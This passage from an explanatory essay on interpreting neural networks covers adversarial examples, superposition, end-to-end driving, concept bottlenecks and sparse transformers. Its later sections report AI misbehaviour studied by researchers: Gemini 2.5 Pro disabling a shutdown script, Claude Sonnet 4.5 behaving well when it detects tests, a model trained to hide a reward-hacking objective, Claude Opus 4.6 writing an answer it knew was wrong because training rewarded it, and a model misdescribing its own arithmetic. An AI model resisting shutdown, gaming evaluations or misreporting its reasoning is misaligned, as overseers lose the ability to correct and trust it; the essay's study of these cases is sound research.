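The paper prompted a published discussion. Gabriel Goh found that faint traces of visible properties in the alterations could account for a small amount of the accuracy with random labels. This objection is weaker for the fixed rule, where the visible properties mostly point to the wrong answer. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial inputs that didn't transfer to other networks and couldn't be used to train a good classifier. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs", meaning blind spots in one particular set of weights.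 Ilyas's group had already accepted that adversarial inputs could also have other causes. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), they thanked the commenters for refining their understanding, for example by making some useful non-robust patterns visible.

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) raises a different objection. If the invisible patterns were as useful as the natural properties of images, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone, not just how to assign labels. The wrong-label experiment doesn't test this, so it is stronger evidence that the patterns help with a particular classification task than that they are important properties of the things photographed.

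### Overlapping directions

Other researchers suspect that adversarial inputs arise from superposition, in which a layer stores many features in overlapping directions. Suppose a layer has one direction for "gibbon" and 400 other features whose directions each have a positive overlap of 0.1 with it. The layer's reading for "gibbon" is then the amount of that feature plus 0.1 times the amount of each of the others. On an ordinary photograph, only a few of the others are active. Five of them at a strength of 1 would add 0.5 to the reading, and a later unit can learn to ignore any reading below 1.

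An attacker can instead nudge each of the 400 features by 0.05. The reading for "gibbon" then rises by 400 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 2, well above the threshold, although no single feature has changed much. The sum has the same form as the linear classifier's, with features in place of pixels. But this version also explains which directions are dangerous, namely those in which many overlaps add up.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the idea on toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstructed them. When the features were rarely active at the same time, the networks stored more of them, which made the networks easier to attack. Training the networks to resist attacks made them store fewer features.

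In a real image classifier, ResNet18, Gorton and Lewis could test whether training a network to resist attacks reduces superposition, but not whether reducing superposition makes it harder to fool. They say that they have no way to change superposition directly in a real network. Sparse autoencoders reconstructed activations more accurately in the versions trained to resist attacks, which suggests less superposition. Strong attacks on the standard version also increased the number of active dictionary directions in the last layer from about 126 to 351, as the explanation predicts.

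Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the overlaps to predict the attacks themselves. In their toy task, a network had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in its input, after compressing that evidence into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They used the weights to calculate the most effective change to the input, then compared it with the change that a standard attack algorithm found. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are unrelated, was between 0.92 and 0.97. When they gave every class its own dimension, all 1,000 attempted attacks failed.

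They also varied how often the classes occurred together in the training data. Strong correlations led separately trained networks to arrange the classes in nearly the same way, and 98% of the attacks on one network then worked on another. Without correlations, the arrangements differed, and only 5% of the attacks transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the output of small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10. When the layer had only two dimensions for the ten classes, the overlaps between classes in that layer predicted which other classes an attack would disturb, with a correlation of 0.89. In one case, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the one for "horse". With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. Attacks still succeeded in these wider networks, so overlap between classes in that layer can't be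 the main reason they work there. The researchers say that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but that they haven't shown it to be necessary.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) found evidence against the simplest version of the explanation, that resisting attacks always requires less superposition. They counted the features in a layer with a sparse autoencoder, giving little weight to directions that carried little of the total activity. When the task was hard for the size of the network, training against attacks reduced the count by up to 60%. The count rose when the network had capacity to spare, up to fourfold in the deep layers of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. Gorton and Lewis studied the same type of network on ImageNet, a much harder task, so both groups could be right. But both relied on sparse autoencoders, whose dictionaries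 vary with their size and random starting point.

The amount of superposition may matter less than its arrangement. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (Elimadi, 2026) reports that the features a network dropped during adversarial training interfered with others more, on average, than those it kept. The features it kept tended to form pairs pointing in opposite directions. Activating one feature in such a pair gives the other a negative value, which the rectified linear function sets to zero. Gorton and Lewis likewise found that vulnerability dipped when features formed opposite pairs.

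None of these experiments shows that superposition causes adversarial errors in large networks. The causal tests used toy networks, and nobody in this work has reduced the overlaps in a large network while leaving everything else unchanged. Large networks do have the crowding that the explanation requires. Llama 3 8B, for instance, chooses among more than 128,000 vocabulary items using vectors of 4,096 numbers.

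The calculation with 400 features uses only the vehicles of representation, which are the directions and their overlaps, so it gives the same answer whatever the features represent. That content matters only for some further questions. Explaining why the network classified the truck as a car rather than a frog requires knowing which direction belongs to which class. Knowing that two directions stand for cats and dogs, which look alike in photographs, helps explain why they overlap.

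### When people have no concept for the property

If Ilyas and colleagues are right, some networks classify photographs partly by properties that people have never noticed or named. The group concludes that no explanation of such a network can be both faithful and meaningful to people, and that methods meant to give tidier explanations hide some of what the network uses. These properties would be what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, and they would affect correct answers as well as errors.

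The conclusion is a little too strong. "The network relied partly on a pattern that predicts the label but is invisible to people" is a faithful explanation that anyone can understand, though it is incomplete. A hospital could learn from it that a scanner upgrade might ruin the network's accuracy, for example, but a radiologist couldn't learn what the network had found in a particular scan.

Buckner (2020), in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning*, asks what these properties are. They might be real patterns in nature that people can't perceive, in which case scientists should want to study them. They might also be artefacts of the way a network processes its data. Buckner compares artefacts to lens flare in a photograph. The bright spots don't correspond to objects in the scene, but the camera isn't broken, and someone who understands lenses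 can use the flare to work out where the sun was. An artefact can therefore be predictive and still mislead anyone who takes it for part of the scene. Buckner argues that we need a theory of the artefacts that deep networks produce before we can decide whether to trust, correct for or discard such patterns.

The wrong-label experiment doesn't show which of these possibilities is right. The invisible patterns helped a new network classify ordinary photographs, so they aren't just accidents of one network's weights. But networks of similar design could share an artefact, as cameras with similar lenses do.

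Some researchers doubt that the properties are so foreign. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many non-robust patterns are small, highly predictive parts of things that people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker could alter the few pixels that matter to such a part without changing the animal as a whole. If so, we already have words for much of what the network uses, even if we wouldn't have guessed that it relied on so little. Gorton and Lewis briefly suggest, without testing it, that the changes in the wrong-label experiment are combinations of ordinary features that interfere with each other. This would also remove the need for new concepts.

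In *Semantics and explanation*, Browne and Swift compare the counterfactual explanations "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" and "the panda would have been a gibbon if these pixels had been slightly different". The two have the same form, and the same kind of search can find both, but only the first seems to explain anything. Browne and Swift attribute the difference to meaning, and conclude that satisfactory explanations of deep networks will require interpreting their hidden layers.

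This seems right for images, where a single pixel value means almost nothing to us. It doesn't follow for the loan, because "income" already has a meaning on the application form. That meaning doesn't make the loan explanation more faithful than the one about pixels, since each correctly describes what the system would have done. But the explanation about pixels isn't informative to a person.

### Has explanation made networks harder to fool?

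The most widely used defence is adversarial training, in which the network is trained on adversarial inputs with their correct labels. Goodfellow and his co-authors minimised the average of the errors on each original image and its altered copy. This reduced the error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the network's average confidence on the digits it still misclassified was 81.4%. Later versions replace the single step used to alter each input with a search for the most harmful change within the limit, then adjust the weights to reduce the error it causes.

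Adversarial training doesn't require anyone to know why the network was vulnerable or what it represents. However, an explanation of the vulnerability did contribute to robustness. Researchers had trained networks on adversarial inputs before, but finding each input took a slow search. The linear explanation led to the single-step method, which was fast enough to make the training practical. That explanation doesn't refer to what the network represents.

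RobustBench, a public leaderboard, measures progress by the share of test images that a network still classifies correctly under a set of strong attacks. For CIFAR-10, a common limit allows each pixel value to change by up to 8/255, or about 3% of its range, which people can hardly see. Salvatore and colleagues report that a standard network with 94.78% accuracy on ordinary images scores 0% on this test. Two robust networks from 2020 score 43.21% and 60.04%, and one from 2023 scores 71.07%, which still leaves more than a quarter of the images misclassified after more than ten years of work on the problem. These scores may be too high, because a stronger attack could cause more errors.

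No method guided by a network's internals has a comparable result. Giving each class its own dimension stopped every attack on Stevinson's toy network, but not on the image classifiers. Reducing superposition throughout a real network might help, but Gorton and Lewis say they have no way to do this. Ilyas's group did produce a fairly robust network without attacking it during training. They started with an unrelated picture and changed it until the last hidden layer of an existing robust network responded much as it did to, say, a particular photo of a dog. They then trained a new network on thousands of such pictures. This method used internal activations, but nobody had to interpret them, and the existing network had become robust through adversarial training.

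### Are robust networks easier to understand?

Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that adversarial training made a network's weights more localised and easier to interpret. Later studies found that a robust network's input gradients tend to follow the outlines of objects, while a standard network's look like noise. Ilyas and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple two-class problem, in which robust training can bring the gradient's direction closer to that of the line between the centres of the classes.

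The images that Salvatore's group generated from noise show how limited the improvement is. For the network that scored 71.07%, some of the images were recognisable for "horse", "dog" and "deer", the classes with the lowest dimensions. Most of the other classes still gave noise, and none of the images from the network that scored 43.21% were recognisable.

Slopes and generated images also show more about how a network responds to inputs than about the steps inside it. Gorton and Lewis's sparse autoencoders fitted robust networks better than standard ones. But Bereska's group found that robust networks can have more features, so any gain in clarity can't always come from having fewer of them. The group suggests that properties closer to human concepts may replace shortcuts, but didn't measure this. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026)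 compared standard language models with matching adversarially trained versions and found that simpler representations didn't reliably go with smaller circuits. A robust model's activations may be easier to divide into parts even when just as many parts contribute to a task.

### Small changes that alter the explanation

Attackers can also target the explanation of a network's output. In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues made imperceptible changes to images so that a network gave the same label but the saliency map highlighted a different region. The network itself was unmodified, unlike the classifiers that were built to fool LIME and SHAP.

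A network that outputs the larger of two inputs shows how this can happen:

y = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

For the input (0.51, 0.50), the output is 0.51. It is sensitive to small changes in x₁ but not in x₂, so a saliency map would highlight only x₁. Changing x₁ and x₂ by just 0.01 each, to (0.50, 0.51), leaves the output at 0.51, but the map would then highlight only x₂.

Both maps are faithful, because the slopes differ at the two points. A fragile explanation can be true, but it is a poor guide to what the network would do with a slightly different picture. Shapley values are much steadier here. With (0, 0) as the baseline, they change only from 0.26 and 0.25 to 0.25 and 0.26, because they are calculated from larger changes to the inputs.

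An attacker might instead change the label while keeping the explanation the same, so that an inspector sees nothing unusual. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) offers a guarantee against this for classifiers that take a vote over many random groups of inputs, such as words from a text. An attacker who alters a few words can change only the votes of groups that contain at least one of them. To change the result, the altered words must affect enough votes, which gives them high importance scores. The method can therefore guarantee that, if the attacker alters no more than a stated number of words, at least a certain number of them will be among the highest-scoring. This guarantee comes from counting votes, so it holds whatever the network behind each vote represents.

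## If end-to-end training works, what is explanation for?

Adversarial training makes networks harder to fool without anyone interpreting them. Many engineers think they can get most of what people want from a neural network without knowing what happens inside it, as long as the training data are good enough and the system passes demanding tests. This view often goes together with end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole task from raw input to final output and designers specify no intermediate steps.

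### From camera to steering wheel

The older way to build a self-driving car is to divide the job into stages. One program finds lane markings and other vehicles in the camera image, another uses them to plan a path, and a third steers the car along it. Each stage passes on something an engineer can read, such as a list of objects and their positions. If the car hits a parked van, she can check whether the van was on the list. If it wasn't, the detector failed. Otherwise, the fault is in a later stage.

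*End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues, 2016) describes how Nvidia replaced all these stages with a single network, later called PilotNet, that takes in a camera image and produces a steering command. The researchers recorded about 72 hours of human driving and trained the network to give the same command as the driver. Good driving provides no examples of getting back into the lane, so they added images from cameras to the left and right of the centre, and paired each with the steering that would correct the car's position within two seconds.

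"End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars" argued that designers choose intermediate goals, such as finding lane markings, because people can understand them, which doesn't guarantee the best driving. Separate training may penalise a lane detector equally for missing a faded line that doesn't affect the steering and for missing a line on the next bend. End-to-end training instead adjusts every part of the network to improve the final result.

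PilotNet steered about 98% of the time on a typical trip, excluding lane changes and turns. If each human takeover lasted six seconds, as the researchers' simulator assumed, that would be 12 takeovers an hour. The network also drove 10 miles of motorway without a takeover. The researchers could see the outline of an unpaved road in the activations of its early layers, although nobody had labelled any roads. But they could not clearly separate the part of the network that finds the road from the part that steers, and if PilotNet hit a van, there would be no list of detected objects to check.

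Nvidia soon wanted an explanation anyway, partly to improve the system and partly so that people would trust it. In *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers a Car*, Bojarski, Choromanski and colleagues (2017) averaged the activations in each of PilotNet's image-processing layers to get one map per layer. They enlarged the map from the deepest layer, multiplied it by the map from the layer before, and repeated this back to the original image. The result highlighted lane markings, the bases of other cars and, on roads without markings, parked cars or grass at the edge.

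This calculation never uses the later layers that turn the image into a steering command, so it would produce the same map even if those layers ignored the lane markings. The researchers therefore ran a separate test on 200 images. When they shifted the highlighted regions sideways, the steering changed nearly as much as when they shifted the whole picture, while shifting only the background had a much smaller effect. This is good evidence about which parts of the picture matter, but it doesn't show whether PilotNet represents a parked car as a car or only as a dark edge to avoid.

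Driving companies have since gone much further with end-to-end training, but they have kept intermediate results that people can inspect. In October 2025 Tesla's head of AI software, Ashok Elluswamy, described a network that turns camera images into driving controls and can also output a three-dimensional map of its surroundings, which helps engineers find faults. Waymo said in December 2025 that it trains the parts of its system together and that they exchange learned vectors. The system also produces an explicit record of objects and road layout, which Waymo uses to check planned paths and build simulations. In January 2026 Nvidia presented Alpamayo, a driving model that writes out reasons for its manoeuvres. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that in cars it would run alongside an older system whose steps engineers can trace, with a separate evaluator choosing between them.

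These outputs can make a car safer without explaining how it drives. A network might draw the van correctly on its map and still steer into it, because the steering doesn't depend on the map. A separate program that rejects any path through an object on the map would still prevent the crash.

### The engineers' case

The best-known argument for leaving intermediate steps to the machine is "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. He pointed out that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly built their own understanding of the task into their programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use more computing power, mainly search and learning, eventually did much better. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed researchers who had tried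 to capture how people understand the game. Sutton concluded that the contents of minds are too complex for designers to write down in simple terms.

His examples support a conclusion about how to build systems. They leave open whether people can learn anything useful from a system once it is built, although they suggest that its internal steps may not be the ones a designer would have chosen.

The philosopher Alex John London, also writing in 2019, argued that medicine already accepts treatments that work for unknown reasons. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. More fundamentally, London argued that medical theories about mechanisms have often been incomplete or wrong, and that treatments which made sense in theory have turned out to be useless or harmful. He would therefore trust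 a careful trial more than a plausible mechanism. He thinks hospitals should require the same kind of evidence for a diagnostic network, and should use the network only for the purpose for which it has been validated.

In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan argues that it is unclear what people mean when they call a model interpretable, and that they usually want interpretability for some other purpose, such as checking that a decision was justified or didn't discriminate. If so, they can often pursue those aims directly, by measuring how reliable the system is or comparing its results for different groups. This is a useful correction to the assumption that every problem with a network requires examining its internals. But some of those aims require knowing what information the system used, and comparing groups' approval rates alone can't show that.

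In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticize mechanistic interpretability in particular. They compare a large model to the weather, which nobody predicts by following individual molecules. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while people want an explanation short enough to keep in mind. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, a vastly smaller model could probably do the same job. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, where the danger often lies.

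They think the field's record confirms this. In one of their examples, DeepMind researchers spent months studying Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and found a group of units that seemed to carry out a certain task. When the format of the task changed slightly, those units did worse, so other parts of the model must have been involved too.

The argument about compression is strong against attempts to summarise a whole model, but weaker against explanations of single behaviours, which can leave out most of the model because most of it makes little difference to the answer. Hendrycks and Hiscott object to tracing circuits, but they favour another way of studying a network's internals, called representation engineering. Researchers find and change patterns of activity across many units, for example to make a model more honest. This still depends on identifying what a pattern of activity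 represents.

### What tests leave open

Suppose a car has driven n miles without a serious failure. If failures occurred at a rate of r per mile, the chance of seeing none would be e^(−rn), which falls to 5% when rn is about 3. The test therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 3/n. PilotNet's 10 miles of motorway don't rule out a takeover every three or four miles. American drivers cause a little more than one death per 100 million miles, and showing that a car stays below one per 100 million would take about 300 million miles without a death.

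Even this assumes that the roads, the weather and the software stay the same. London's comparison with drugs is less reassuring here, because a network's inputs can change much more from year to year than the human body does. A trial of aspirin stays informative for decades, but a hospital that buys a new scanner may have to test its diagnostic network again.

A model can also score well on a test despite having learned something wrong, if the test data contain the same misleading pattern as the training data. Rich Caruana and colleagues described an example in 2015. In the 1990s, researchers had trained several systems to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send the others home. One system, which produced readable rules, learned that asthma lowers the risk. Patients with asthma did die less often, because doctors recognised the danger and sent them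 straight to intensive care. A neural network was more accurate, but the researchers decided not to use it on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see. More testing on past records would only have confirmed that the pattern predicted survival.

Another difficulty is that some language models can recognise a test. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, an essay that Google DeepMind's interpretability team published in late 2025, describes how Anthropic checked Claude Sonnet 4.5 before releasing it. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%, but it had also become much better at noticing tests, and it behaved well when it noticed. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in the activations associated with this awareness.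 When they subtracted it, the rate rose to about 8%. The researchers had to check that the edit hadn't caused the bad behaviour in some other way, but without looking inside the model they would have had little reason to doubt the 0% result.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, accepts that accuracy matters but denies that people usually have to give up understanding to get it. In a 2019 article she argued that for high-stakes decisions, engineers should use models that are interpretable from the start instead of explaining black boxes afterwards. One of her examples is a short set of rules for predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. The rules predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three earlier offences, and for anyone with more than three, and no arrest for everyone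 else. They were about as accurate as COMPAS, the risk tool with 137 variables that Dressel and Farid studied.

A defendant can check such a rule himself. If a clerk has recorded four offences instead of one, the defendant can see that the error changed the result. The rule also needs no separate explanation, which might be unfaithful to it. It could still be unfair, since it treats men differently from women, but anyone who reads the rule can see that difference.

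Rudin makes this claim mainly about data in which each entry already means something, such as age or number of offences. It is much less clear that a short list of rules could recognise a bird from pixels. For images, she and others have designed networks whose internal steps people are supposed to be able to follow. These designs restore something like the stages that end-to-end training removed.

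### Forcing a network through named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) proposed one such design in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first part of the network predicts concepts that people have chosen, such as wing colour, and the second part uses only those predictions to name the species. In the joint version, training minimises

task error + λ × (sum of the concept errors),

where λ sets how much accurate concepts matter compared with accurate answers. In the sequential version, the first part learns the concepts before the second part learns to use its predictions. In the independent version, the second part learns from the true concepts instead.

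The researchers tested the design on photographs of 200 bird species, using 112 concepts, and on knee x-rays that doctors had graded for arthritis, using 10 concepts such as bone spurs.

| Training | Birds: wrong species | Knees: typical error in the grade |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary end-to-end | 17.5% | 0.441 |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 0.418 |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 0.435 |

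Using the concepts did not make predictions worse on the x-rays, where doctors use the same ones to decide the grade. On the birds, it lowered accuracy by about two to seven percentage points. But a radiologist who sees that the network has misclassified a blemish as a bone spur can correct that one value and get a new grade. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

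They also trained a network that predicted the concepts only as a side output. It had the lowest error rate of all on the birds, 16.2%, but correcting its concepts didn't change its answers. Those concepts, like the map in the self-driving car, therefore describe the picture but don't explain the decision.

A bottleneck provides an explanation only if its concepts match their labels. In the bird data, if most photographs of crows showed black wings, the researchers recorded black wings for every crow. A network trained on these labels could learn that "black wings" means "looks like a crow". A more general problem is leakage, in which the value for a concept carries information beyond that concept.

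Suppose that half of all knees have a bone spur, and that half of the knees in each group, with and without a spur, are severely arthritic. Knowing whether a knee has a spur then gives no information about severity. But the first part of a network could output a "bone spur" value of 0.9 for severe knees with a spur, 0.8 for mild knees with one, 0.2 for severe knees without and 0.1 for mild knees without. With a threshold of 0.5, these values identify spurs correctly every time. The exact value also reveals the one bit of information about severity, which the second part can learn to use. A doctor who saw the explanation "severe, because there is a bone spur" would be badly misled.

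Researchers disagree about how much leakage matters. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, treat it as a defect and score separately what leaks from the task into the concepts and what leaks between concepts. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a version that rounds each concept to yes or no before it is passed to the second part of the model, so the decimals can't carry extra information.

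*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) replies that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete. If the list omits "scales", a strict bottleneck may be unable to recognise reptiles, so some leakage is necessary for accuracy. This leakage can be benign, provided training also requires the network to answer correctly when a person supplies all the concepts, which would keep the network accurate and correctable.

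The reply successfully defends the network's usefulness. As for explanation, Espinosa Zarlenga says that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even networks without leakage can't fully explain their predictions. This seems to concede too much. If the second part of the network receives only yes-or-no concepts, those concepts completely determine its answer, right or wrong, whereas with leakage they only partly determine it.

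Improved accuracy after corrections doesn't prove that a network uses only the information its concepts describe, either. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports a variant whose accuracy rises steadily as people correct more of its concepts, and takes this as evidence of minimal leakage. But if leakage can be benign, a network could improve with every correction and still use other information.

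### Networks with few connections

Engineers can also make a network simpler without deciding in advance what it should represent. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this by removing nearly all the connections. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. They gradually reduced the number they kept, until only about one weight in a thousand remained in the sparsest models. When each unit has only a few connections, the network can't easily spread a concept across many units.

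They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, with everything outside the circuit fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about a sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

One task was to close quoted text with the same mark, single or double, that opened it. The circuit has nine connections. One unit is active at any quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. Later, an attention step finds where the first unit was active and copies the second unit's value from there, which determines the closing mark. The circuit is made of the model's own weights, so it involves no stand-in or error nodes.

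Another task was to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list was inside another list. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages these marks over the whole text, and chooses two brackets if the average is high enough. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. In a text of 10 tokens, one opening bracket gives an average of 0.1 and two give 0.2, so the model is right both times. But if the text with two opening brackets grows to 20 tokens, the average falls to 0.1, and we would expect the model to wrongly close only one.

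Gao and colleagues tried this and found that long lists did fool the model, even with all its other parts in place. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. The researchers also fooled the sparse model into adding a second bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. The circuit showed where to look for these errors, which someone who only ran tests might have found by chance.

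This understanding takes a lot of computation and manual work. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability, and the researchers don't expect them ever to be as efficient. They had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, still lists this as a challenge. They studied only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and each took about a day. Sutton's lesson has held up well here, because nobody will use that much extra computation for a model that has to compete.

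The researchers therefore also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the type of quotation mark in the sparse model and translated that change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A second test, on the punctuation at the end of a line of code, had a weaker effect.

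In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether people could explain the remaining weights one at a time. They deleted a weight, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write a short program describing those places. Suppose deleting the weight raises the model's error by 0.010. Restoring it only where the description applies leaves 0.002 of the increase, so the description accounts for 80% of the effect. Restoring it only everywhere else leaves 0.009, so the other places account for 10%. The description's score is the lower of 0.8 and 1 − 0.1, which is 0.8, so it passes their threshold of 0.75.

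On new text, the descriptions held up reliably for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6% in another sparse model, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two ordinary models. Sparse training helps, but most of the nonzero weights still have no short description. The method also explains only when a weight matters, for example near words such as "called" and "shouted", and not what it contributes there.

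### Do internal methods beat simpler ones?

If understanding a network's internals helps with practical problems, methods based on it should do better than simpler ones. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a widely discussed comparison of methods for detecting harmful requests to Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. Some of the requests were disguised by tricks that weren't in the training data. A sparse autoencoder should have had an advantage here, because if a few of its dictionary entries represented the idea of harm, a detector built on them should not have relied on accidental features of the training examples.

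Instead, a plain linear probe on the model's activations was nearly perfect even on the new tricks, scoring a randomly chosen harmful request above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99.9% of the time. Detectors that used a single dictionary entry couldn't fit even the training examples. Those that used about 20 entries did well on familiar kinds of request but distinctly worse on new ones. Probes trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions also did worse than probes on the original activations, so the dictionary had lost some of the relevant information.

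Smith and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model has no simple concept of harmful intent or the dictionary had missed it. They decided to give this research lower priority. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues later tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that the dictionaries recovered only 9% of those features (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026).

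The autoencoders did help the DeepMind team in one way, by revealing a flaw in its data. A dictionary entry for question marks separated the harmful examples from the harmless ones, because only the harmless set contained questions. The researchers removed this and other accidental differences before comparing the methods, so the probe also benefited from the autoencoder. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, a 2025 conference paper, found that simpler methods could also reveal such flaws.

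These results count against the expectation that a list of the network's features would be the best place to start. They don't support relying on tests alone, because the linear probe also reads the network's internals.

Another practical problem is finding out what objective a model is pursuing when its outputs don't reveal it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective: getting high scores from the automated scoring systems used in training, including by exploiting their known quirks. One quirk was giving higher scores to recipes that contained chocolate, whether or not it belonged there. Four teams who didn't know the objective had three days to investigate. Three of them had the model's weights and training data, and all three discovered the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the data and conversations with the model. The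 fourth team could only talk to the model and didn't discover the objective.

The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two it needed. The result is still sometimes cited as a success for examining a model's internals.

*AuditBench* (2026), by Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, makes such comparisons on a larger scale. It contains 56 models with behaviours they don't disclose when asked, such as deferring to the user or favouring a country. An AI agent investigates each model with different sets of tools. Tools that read the model's internals sometimes helped, but the agent did best with tools that only prompted the model in many different ways. Some tools that worked well on their own didn't help the agent, so part of the problem may be that it used them poorly.

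DeepMind's team concluded from its own results that it should stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and instead judge its work by whether it helps with specific safety problems (Nanda 2025, in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*). The team's essay recommends trying the simplest method first. For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down, the researchers investigated by reading its chain of thought, without examining its activations. The chain of thought suggested that the model was confused about whether finishing its maths problems took priority. After the researchers added an instruction that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

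Developers have also begun to report evidence from activations when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, describes training episodes in which the model worked out one answer to a maths problem but kept writing another, which faulty training data had rewarded. Dictionary entries that Anthropic associates with panic and anxiety were active in these episodes. Anthropic's engineers could use these entries to search for similar cases, but the faulty reward explains the wrong answer much better.

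### Useful and valid

A method can control what a network does without explaining it. Subtracting one direction made Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehave in tests, but it didn't show how the model recognises a test or how it uses that information. The DeepMind essay says the researchers' understanding was highly incomplete and presents this as an advantage of the method. Similarly, removing directions for race and gender reduced bias in hiring decisions without showing where the bias came from.

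An explanation can also be correct without having an obvious use. Tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 didn't improve its arithmetic, but it showed that the model's description of its method was false, which matters to anyone who relies on such descriptions.

An explanation can be useful without being correct, so success on a practical task is limited evidence that it is correct. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 forum post, argues that if researchers compare every internal method with easier methods that don't use the model's internals, they will keep only the work that improves the score, whether or not it produces understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* added that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years.

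These warnings are fair, but DeepMind's proposal still leaves room for understanding. It accepts correct predictions as a practical test, such as predicting that a certain small change to a prompt will stop a model from deceiving people. The bracket circuit passes this test because researchers used it to predict errors that they then found. Explanations that fit everything already known but predict nothing new fare worse, and they are the ones that most need testing.

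How valid an explanation needs to be depends on what people want to do with it. An engineer who has to stop a chatbot from answering dangerous questions can use a probe that works without settling what it means, as long as she keeps testing it. Scientists need more. As Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has pointed out, networks can predict patterns in DNA and proteins without giving biologists any insight into them, and a more accurate network wouldn't provide that insight. He also mentions decisions that the law requires someone to explain. A woman refused a phone contract is entitled to know how the company actually used her data, and making the network treat the next applicant fairly wouldn't give her that information.
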